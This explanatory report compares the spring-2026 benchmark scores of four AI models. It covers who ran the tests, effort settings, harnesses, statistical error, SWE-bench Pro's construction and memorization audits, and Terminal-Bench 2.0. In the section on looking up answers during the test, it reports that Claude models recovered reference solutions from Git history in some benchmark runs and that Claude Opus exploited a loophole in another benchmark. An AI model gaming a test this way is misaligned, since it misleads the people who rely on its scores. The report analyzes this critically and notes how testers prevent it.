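# Claude Opus 4.7's benchmark results compared with Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

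## The four models and how to read their scores

Claude Opus 4.7 is a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, reason and operate software. The American company Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026. People compare such models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. In nine weeks of early 2026, three laboratories announced four models, each with a table of these scores, and anyone choosing among them had to work out from the tables which model was better at what.

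Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was released first. TechInformed reported that Google lists it on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, as a public preview with a release date of 19 February 2026. "Preview" here meant that the model was unfinished but open to the public. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google offered the model to developers, businesses and ordinary users of the Gemini app at the same time, and promised general availability soon.

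"Preview" has a different meaning in the name of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic confined it to defensive security work and said it had no plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). After an initial period of free credits, they were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Almost nobody else could use the model or rerun Anthropic's tests of it.

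Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was available to everyone, at a fifth of that price. Anthropic said in its launch post that the model was "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, and that it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the new model's hacking skills specifically.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April to paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding tool (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The next day it added the model to its API, which lets other companies' software call the model, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI also released a more expensive variant, GPT-5.5 Pro, alongside the standard version. In this report, "GPT-5.5" without a suffix means the standard version.

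Anthropic's launch table for Opus 4.7 leaves out GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. The standard versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by 7.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by less than four on each of the other tests tabulated below. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages, so 64.3% is 10.9 points above 53.4%.) Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changes the models' order only on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Opus 4.7 was three points ahead of GPT-5.4 on that test at its launch and less than a point behind GPT-5.5 a week later.

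### The published scores

The Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 columns below come from OpenAI's launch table. The Mythos Preview column comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document published with that model to report its ability and safety tests. The Gemini column comes from Google DeepMind's equivalent document, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

Two scores in the table come from other sources. The CyberGym score for Mythos Preview is rounded and comes from *Opus 4.7 Part 1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who took it from the Opus 4.7 system card. The OSWorld-Verified score for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the table for a newer model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind published that score in May, having given none in February. Anthropic labels the OSWorld-Verified row "OSWorld" for Mythos Preview. A dash means that none of these documents has a figure.

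| Benchmark (scores in %) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software projects) | 64.3 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working at the command line) | 69.4 | 82 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.2 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 46.9 | 56.8 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
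| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 64.7 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 78.0 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 76.2 (May) |
| CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | 73.1 | 83 | 81.8 | — |
| Main source | OpenAI, launch table | Anthropic, system card | OpenAI, launch table | Google DeepMind, model card |

### Who ran the tests, and under what conditions

Each laboratory tests its own model and mostly copies its rivals' published scores, so a table comparing the four models combines results from separate tests. Anthropic states under its Mythos Preview table that competitors' figures come from their developers' system cards or from benchmark leaderboards. For example, Google DeepMind's score of 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Pro appears in its own February document, Anthropic's table of 7 April, OpenAI's table of 23 April and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)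 for the later Claude Opus 4.8. All four tables repeat one laboratory's result, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

Sometimes, though, the owner of a benchmark does the scoring, as Scale AI does for MCP Atlas, a test of multi-step work with software tools. Google DeepMind listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.2% on it in February. By late April, OpenAI's table listed the same model at 78.2%, and that nine-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between the four models above. OpenAI took its figure from Scale AI after an April update, and Anthropic attributes a change in its own Opus 4.6 score to Scale AI's revised grading.

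Laboratories sometimes run a rival's model themselves. Anthropic did this to check whether models had already seen the questions in CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts. It rewrote some of the questions and gave them to its own model and two competitors. Mythos Preview ran at "max", its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4 Pro ran at "high", although OpenAI reports its own results at "xhigh". This difference may not have affected what Anthropic was checking, but it shows why a maker's own figure is often the fairer one to cite, even though the maker has reason to choose conditions that suit its model.

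These settings are effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Opus 4.7 has five: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The xhigh level was new with this release. More effort usually raises the score but takes more time and tokens, so a customer who turns it down to save money should not expect the published score. Caitlin Colgrove of the software company Hex, an early tester, said in a comment Anthropic published with the launch that low-effort Opus 4.7 was roughly equal to medium-effort Opus 4.6. The level names are not a common scale across companies. OpenAI ran its models at xhigh, Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high", and Anthropic's standard setting for Mythos Preview was max, with scores averaged over five trials. These documents don't show whether the three settings gave the models equal amounts of reasoning.

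OpenAI adds that it ran its tests in a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's in some cases. The scores may therefore not quite match the performance that paying customers get.

A model also needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions, such as running a command, and returns the results. The harness also sets limits, such as how much text the model may produce in one turn. A fault in the harness can lower the score of a model that might have managed the task. In May Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool of its OSWorld-Verified harness, allowed longer turns, and revised Opus 4.7's score from 78.0% to 82.8%. The model itself had not changed since its April release. The table above keeps the April figure because people compared that one with GPT-5.5 at the time.

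"With tools" and "no tools" in the table show whether the model could search the web and run code while answering. Tools raise each model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by seven to eleven points, so one model's with-tools score can't be meaningfully compared with another's no-tools score.

A model can also score high by memorization, reproducing answers it saw in training instead of working them out. Many benchmarks, like training data, draw on public material. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, out of the Mythos Preview system card because it found a large fraction of the images in the training data and saw no good way to measure the effect. To estimate memorization on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it switched off both the search tools and the reasoning, and Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those replies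 were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% share among the short replies a better upper bound on memorization. It also screened its SWE-bench results for memorized solutions.

### How much of a score is chance

Even with identical conditions, two scores can differ by luck. Imagine that a model succeeds on a proportion p of all tasks of some kind, and that a benchmark contains n of them, picked independently. Each task counts as 1 or 0, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the average over n tasks is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the score:

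standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. On a fresh set of 100 tasks of the same kind, its score would fall within about five points of its true rate roughly two times in three. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

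Suppose a second model solves 66 of the 100 tasks. If the two models had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 6.8 points, and a lead of six would mean very little. But they faced the same tasks, and both tend to solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones. If both solve 58 tasks, neither solves 32, the first alone solves 2 and the second alone solves 8, their results differ on only ten tasks. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the task-by-task results, is then 3.1 points, and the lead of six is almost twice as large. A comparison on the same tasks can therefore be much more precise than the simple formula suggests.

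How much sharper the comparison becomes depends on how often the two models succeed on the same tasks, and measuring that requires results for each task. The launch tables give only overall percentages, so the simple formula is the best available guide, and usually a conservative one.

Published scores are often averages over several trials, each of which is one complete attempt at a task. Anthropic used five trials for SWE-bench Pro, and Google DeepMind's methods notes of May describe its scores on that benchmark as averages over five runs (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google DeepMind also marks its score "single attempt", which means that the model gets one try at each task in a run and cannot submit several answers and keep the best.

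An average of several trials is more reliable than a single result because scores can vary considerably from one run to the next. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repairs that involve screenshots and design sketches, Mythos Preview's five trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%.

Repeated attempts cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. Suppose the model that scored 60% on 100 tasks tries each one five times. If it has a 60% chance of success on every attempt, the 500 trials are independent and the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 2.2. If it always solves the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, the four extra rounds add no information and the standard error stays at 4.9 points. Real models fall somewhere between, so using the number of trials in the formula instead of the number of tasks gives a standard error that is too small.

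The USA Mathematical Olympiad is an extreme case because it has only six problems. Anthropic had Mythos Preview attempt each of the 2026 problems ten times and reported a score of 97.6%. That score measures the model's performance on those six problems fairly precisely, but it is a weak guide to how the model would do on the next year's. This part of the uncertainty matters to most people choosing a model, because they will use it for tasks outside the benchmark.

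### What came after

Within six weeks, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May 2026 and scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 4.9 points more than Opus 4.7 but still well below Mythos Preview. By 24 July, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's most capable generally available model was Claude Fable 5. In December 2026, the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The scores in the table date from spring 2026 and are too old to use for choosing a model today.

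## SWE-bench Pro: repairing real software projects

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can make a substantial change to an existing software project without breaking the rest of it. Scale AI published it in September 2025. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points, which is its largest lead over that model in the table above and the one people have argued about most.

### One task from start to finish

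*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes one task in detail. It comes from Open Library, a web application through which the non-profit Internet Archive aims to give every published book its own page. The model starts with the project's repository, the folder that holds all its code, as it stood just before a programmer added a feature. It also gets an issue, a note that reports a bug or asks for an improvement.

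This issue concerns BookWorm, the part of Open Library that looks up missing details about books. BookWorm relies on Amazon and the ISBNdb database, and when their data are missing or malformed, the site can create placeholder entries such as "Book 978...". The requested fix is to add Google Books as a fallback. BookWorm should look up a book by its 13-digit ISBN, copy the title, authors and other fields correctly, handle missing fields, and return nothing if Google Books finds no match or more than one.

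The model then gets a list of requirements, which Scale AI's annotators wrote while referring to the tests. One requires a function named exactly `stage_from_google_books` in a particular file. Another allows the fallback only when Amazon has no result for a 13-digit ISBN and the request carries two specific settings. If a task requires new functions, the model may also get an "interface", which lists their names, inputs and locations. Without it, a model could write a working function under a different name and fail because the tests use the original programmer's name.

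The model then uses its harness to open files, search and edit the code, and run commands. The Open Library requirements list four files that need changes. When the model finishes, the harness collects its edits as a patch, a list of the lines it added and removed.

To grade the patch, the harness applies it to the project and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in one group fail on the old code and should pass once the feature works. The others pass on the old code and must still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The model gets credit if every test passes, whatever the quality of its code. If any test fails, it gets none, so a patch that gets most of the feature right scores the same as an empty one.

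### How Scale AI built the set

Deng and colleagues searched the histories of software projects for pairs of consecutive versions in which the newer version resolved an issue. The older version became the model's starting point. The newer version's changes to test files became the hidden tests, and its other changes became the reference solution. Engineers then built a working environment for each project, ran the tests on the reference solution several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. Human reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

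SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI released 731 of them, from 11 projects, and the laboratories' scores are for this public set. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks, from 12 other projects, private to check later whether models have become good at the public tasks specifically. The remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes scores on these but can't release the code.

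SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark that Pro was meant to improve on, has 500 tasks from Python projects, and 161 of them require changing only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues left tasks that small out of Pro. Pro's reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and its tasks cover JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as well as Python. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, which limits the advantage a model can gain from familiarity with any one project.

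Pro also gives the model much more information about what the tests require. When Deng and colleagues provided only the issue, without the requirements and interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions of an unexpected form. The standard version of Pro therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification. It mostly doesn't test whether the model can work out what a vague request means, which is a large part of a programmer's job.

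The public tasks also include little or no Java, C++ or Rust, and no private company code. Private code seems to be harder, since GPT-5 solved only 15.7% of the tasks drawn from startups' private code. On the public tasks, it solved 41.8% in Scale AI's main run and 25.9% in a run limited to $2 per task. Models will therefore probably do worse on a company's large private codebase than the public scores suggest.

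Deng and colleagues also tried to avoid memorization. They chose public projects with "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected the legal risk of using such code to keep it out of commercial training data. But the code is still on the public internet, where web crawlers can collect it despite the license.

### The scores and their chance variation

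The Pro scores below come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, except those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The task counts are the percentages converted to tasks out of 731. The standard errors are calculated with the formula in the previous section.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Tasks solved, about | Standard error (points) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
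|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8 | 569 | 1.5 | 93.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3 | 470 | 1.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 428 | 1.8 | — |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 422 | 1.8 | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 396 | 1.8 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 390 | 1.8 | 80.8 |

Opus 4.7's standard error is √(0.643 × 0.357/731) = 0.0177, or about 1.8 points. Combining it with GPT-5.5's standard error gives √(1.77² + 1.82²) = 2.5 points, and Opus 4.7's lead of 5.7 points is 2.2 times as large. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in forty. The true margin of error is probably smaller because both models faced the same tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

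The 13.5-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 is almost six times its standard error of 2.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.7's 10.9-point improvement over Opus 4.6 is also clear, at more than four times its standard error. The 0.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 and the 0.8-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 are too small on their own to show a real difference.

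The 731 tasks come from only 11 projects, so they aren't independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Deng and colleagues found that on some projects nearly every model did poorly, while on others certain models solved more than half the tasks. The uncertainty about how the models would do on a project outside these 11 is larger than 1.8 points, and it can't be calculated from the overall percentages.

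Test conditions also affect scores. In Scale AI's own runs, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% in the main test and 17.6% with the $2 limit. Effort levels seem to matter less on this benchmark. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort matched Opus 4.7's best result, which came at max effort. If that best result is the published 64.3%, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised Opus 4.8's score by about five points, which is still nearly as much as Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5.

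OpenAI's numbers have some outside support. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, describes checking its own test setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 result with OpenAI's coding agent.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The argument about memorization began with SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that OpenAI created in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

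One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a model that fixes the bug correctly but uses another name fails.

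The other reason was memorization. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, over as many as 15 turns, and found that all three had evidently been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix for another task when given little more than its ID.

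These faults make the highest scores on Verified look suspicious. OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model. Opus 4.7's score of 87.6% amounts to 438 tasks, so even if it passed all 418 of the others, it must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones. Mythos Preview's 93.9% is about 470 tasks, which means at least 51 faulty ones. A strong model can sometimes guess what a badly written test requires from the conventions of the surrounding code. But remembering the original solution would also help with these tasks, and OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass it.

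OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The company had found some memorization there too, but the cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution.

### The memorization dispute

Two months later OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro row of its GPT-5.5 launch table. The footnote, translated from the Vietnamese version of the page, reads "Labs have noted evidence of memorization in this evaluation." It doesn't name a lab or a model, and it applies to the whole row, including OpenAI's own 58.6%. But this was the only coding test in the table on which Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5, so a reader could easily take the footnote as a reason to discount that lead.

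Anthropic had already reported signs of memorization in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with more programming languages, in its Mythos Preview system card. In one task, the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution, including its exact helper functions. This finding is hard to reconcile with the system card's description of Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage".

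To find out how much memorization had raised the scores, Anthropic gave each patch and the reference solution to an automated auditor, a Claude model. The auditor estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized the answer. Signs of memorization included identical code where other approaches would have worked and distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic also used a simpler, rule-based check for long stretches of matching comments.

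Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by each model in the comparison. If any attempt looked memorized, Anthropic dropped that task for all the models and recalculated their scores on the rest. The result depends on how high a probability counts as memorized. No cutoff is obviously right, so Anthropic tried the full range of cutoffs, from keeping every task to dropping almost all of them.

At a threshold of 0.7, which Anthropic considers deliberately strict, the screen removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so its 24.4-point lead on Pro remained at least 20.9 points. It also stayed well ahead at every other threshold, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks were left.

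Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, which is convincing for a gap that large. But its figures also suggest that some memorization happened. As Anthropic relaxed the threshold to put the suspicious tasks back in, the older models' scores fell, so those tasks were evidently harder than average for them. Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the tasks, though a much better model might also have solved them.

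Because the screen compares the text of two solutions, it can also miss recalled knowledge. In OpenAI's study of Verified, GPT-5.2 recalled from release notes that one version of the web framework Django had added a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the issue didn't mention. A model with this kind of knowledge can write the rest of the patch in its own way, so the patch may not look much like the reference solution.

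Anthropic published much less for Opus 4.7. In a footnote to its launch post, it says that the screens flagged some tasks and that Opus 4.7's margin over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. The footnote does not include the score without those tasks, the threshold used to flag them, or the number flagged.

None of this settles the comparison with GPT-5.5, because Anthropic compared its models only with one another, and two models from the same company may well have memorized similar things. For a fair screen, the auditor would need GPT-5.5's patches for all 731 tasks to check them in the same way.

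Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by about 42 tasks. Suppose a screen removed 10% of the benchmark, or 73 tasks. If the two models had solved equally many of those, Opus 4.7 would still be about 42 tasks ahead. If Opus 4.7 had solved all 73 and GPT-5.5 only 31, they would be about tied. The second case is extreme, but a smaller gap on the removed tasks could easily cut the lead to a size that chance would explain.

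Mythos Preview is in a stronger position because it solved about 141 more tasks than GPT-5.5. A screen that removed 15% of the benchmark would remove only 110 tasks, so Mythos Preview would stay ahead even if it had solved all of them and GPT-5.5 had solved none.

### Looking up the answer during the test

A model that hasn't memorized a solution may still be able to find one while it works. Software projects keep their past versions in a system called Git. If a tester carelessly rolls a project back to an old version, the later versions, including the reference solution, may still be in the folder, where a model that can run commands can read them.

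Claude models seem to try to recover solutions from the Git history more often than their rivals. In a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a speaker named Shi reported that Opus 4.6 had tried this in 25% of the examined runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%, according to AI Engineer's summary. Gemini models tried it in about 1%, and Shi saw no cases among GPT models. The figures include failed attempts, and the summary doesn't give the number of runs. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also found Claude Opus exploiting such a loophole, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

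Testers can prevent this. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on an AI model for science, altered the official SWE-bench Pro environment so that models couldn't get the solutions from Git. When the research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later Git history and blocks internet access, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

In the SWE-bench sections of its system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives the effort level and the number of trials but doesn't mention the Git history. If the Git history in its test environment contained the solutions, some of Opus 4.7's 64.3% could come from looking them up. Anthropic's memorization screen should catch some of these cases, since a copied patch resembles the reference solution whether the model memorized it or looked it up. But Anthropic doesn't say how many such cases there were. This uncertainty affects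 Opus 4.7's score more than GPT-5.5's.

### Later audits

OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its repository, and an OpenAI researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

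Many of the faults are the same as in Verified. Some tests require details the model couldn't have known, and some instructions contradict the tests. For example, one task asks the model to format entries in a table of contents and shows an example with one space at the start of the line, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

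Datacurve reached a similar conclusion. According to ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark*, it found that Pro's tests reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8% of incorrect ones. Both companies had a reason to find fault with Pro, since Datacurve has a rival benchmark and OpenAI's model trailed on Pro. But the two audits agree in substance, and anyone can use the public data to check an example like the missing space.

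The broken tasks cast some doubt on the top scores, much as broken tasks did for Verified. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound. Mythos Preview solved about 569, so it must have passed at least 38 broken ones, or at least 87 if the engineers' count is right. Tests that check too little could account for many of these passes. Some of the others may be lucky guesses or may come from memory or the Git history.

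Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are closer, only 42 tasks apart, so the 200 or more unreliable tasks could affect their order. The order stands if the faults hurt both models equally. Scores on the sound tasks alone would have been the most useful result of OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI didn't publish them.

There is less direct evidence that solutions had leaked into training data. *AgentSeal*, an audit of all 731 public tasks, found 12 with a direct textual match in the public code collections it searched. That is less than 2%, but the companies' own training data may contain many more matches.

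The models rank in the opposite order on DeepSWE. Its 113 tasks have newly written solutions that were not online when the benchmark came out, and its prompts are shorter than Pro's. ChatAI listed GPT-5.5 at 70%, GPT-5.4 at 56% and Opus 4.7 at 54%. With so few tasks, the standard error of the 16-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is about 6.4 points, so that gap is also unlikely to be luck. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to show that memorization caused the reversal. For instance, DeepSWE's solutions are around 5.5 times as long as Pro's, and GPT-5.5 may be better at larger jobs with less guidance. But a buyer can't conclude from Pro alone that Opus 4.7 was the better programmer.

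The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its overall rankings, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported. The highest Pro score OpenAI mentions in its audit is 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. The 80.3% score is only 2.5 points above Mythos Preview's, and with this many faulty tasks, it is hard to tell whether such a small gain reflects better programming.

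## Terminal-Bench 2.0: working at the command line

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 13.3 points, the widest gap between the two in the opening table. The benchmark tests whether a model can do a whole job at the command line, the text window in which programmers control a computer by typing commands. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed it. When they published their paper, *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the best models scored below 65%. The laboratories ran the test under quite different conditions, which account for part of GPT-5.5's lead.

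### What the model has to do

Each task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026): a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so the model can install software or delete files without affecting the tester's computer. The reference solution shows that the task can be solved. Each task also has a time limit and a recommended amount of processing power and memory. The 89 tasks cover subjects including software engineering, security, scientific computing and games.

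Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of language models, publishes one of the tasks as an example. The model must use Yelp reviews stored in the container to train a fastText classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and the classifier must correctly classify at least 62% of a private set of Yelp reviews.

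The instruction states the goal but not the method. The model has to find out how the reviews are stored, convert them into a format that fastText can read, install the software and train a first classifier. The two requirements conflict to some extent, because settings that improve accuracy often make the file larger. A careful model will therefore train several versions, check each one on reviews it has set aside, and shrink the best. Every training run uses part of the time limit. At the end, the harness runs the tests inside the container, and the model gets credit only if they all pass.

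Unlike SWE-bench Pro, which grades a patch, Terminal-Bench grades the state in which the model leaves the container, so any route to the right result counts. Epoch AI points out that the model must keep track of files and running programs and plan steps that nobody has spelled out.

### The scores

The scores below come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, except those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The standard errors come from the same formula as before, with 89 tasks. (Terminal-Bench Hard, which Artificial Analysis includes in its composite index, is a separate test.)

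| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Tasks solved, about | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 74 | 4.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.0 | 73 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1 | 67 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | 62 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 61 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | 58 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 is about 12 tasks. The standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.9²) = 6.3 points, and the lead is 2.1 times as large. If the two models were equally good, a gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in thirty. Opus 4.7's lead of 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro is 2.2 times its standard error. GPT-5.5's lead is more than twice as large, but it is only about equally strong as statistical evidence because Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks. As on SWE-bench Pro, the true margin of error is probably smaller.

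The smaller gaps mean very little. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are less than one task apart, and so are Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Opus 4.7's four-point improvement over Opus 4.6 amounts to only three or four tasks.

Scores also vary from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzes 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. It found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Some variation remained even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove deliberate randomness from a model's output. Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks, so its single-run scores are likely to vary more. Anthropic averaged its scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview over five attempts per task, or 445 attempts per model. OpenAI's launch page doesn't give the number of attempts behind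 GPT-5.5's score.

### Thinking on or off

According to a footnote in its launch post, Anthropic turned off thinking (the reasoning that effort levels control) for Opus 4.7's run. Mythos Preview ran at max effort with a budget of a million tokens per task, so the 12.6-point gap between the two Claude models reflects a difference in settings as well as in ability. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, which also allowed it to reason at length.

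A later run suggests that working without thinking lowered Opus 4.7's score little, if at all. *FACET* (2026), a paper on creating practice tasks for terminal agents, gives the effort levels behind some scores on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% there at max effort, 3.3 points lower than its launch score without thinking, even though most models did better on the corrected version than on the original.

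The time limit is a likely explanation, since a model that reasons longer has less time left to do the work. Anthropic may have switched off thinking because of this, though the footnote doesn't include a reason.

### Codex or Terminus-2

Anthropic ran both of its models in Terminus-2, a harness that the developers of Terminal-Bench published with the tasks. Terminus-2 works with any company's model. The model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout the task, reads the screen and decides what to type next.

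OpenAI doesn't name the harness it used for GPT-5.5, but it was almost certainly Codex, its own coding tool. Codesota's *Codex / GPT-5.5* records a leaderboard score of 82.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex on 27 April, four days after the launch. That is within a point of OpenAI's 82.7%. The model did much worse in Terminus-2, scoring 73.2% according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026).

The evidence for GPT-5.4 is even clearer. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares results in Terminus-2 with results in each company's own tool (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google). GPT-5.4 got 76.0% in Codex and 55.1% in Terminus-2, so OpenAI's published 75.1% is very unlikely to have come from Terminus-2.

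| Model | 2.0, own tool (%) | 2.0, Terminus-2 (%) | 2.1, own tool (%) | 2.1, Terminus-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 77.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 63.0 | 67.1 | 70.7 |

Changing the harness shifts GPT-5.4's score by about 21 points, or almost 19 tasks. That is more than the gap between the first and last models in the table of published scores. The two OpenAI models do much better in Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro does slightly better in Terminus-2, and for Opus 4.6 the better harness depends on the version of the benchmark.

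Newer models' scores also vary with the harness. On version 2.1, Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% in Terminus-2 and 78.9% in Claude Code. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists a score of 82.7% from Anthropic's use of a third harness, mini-SWE-agent. The effort levels may also have differed.

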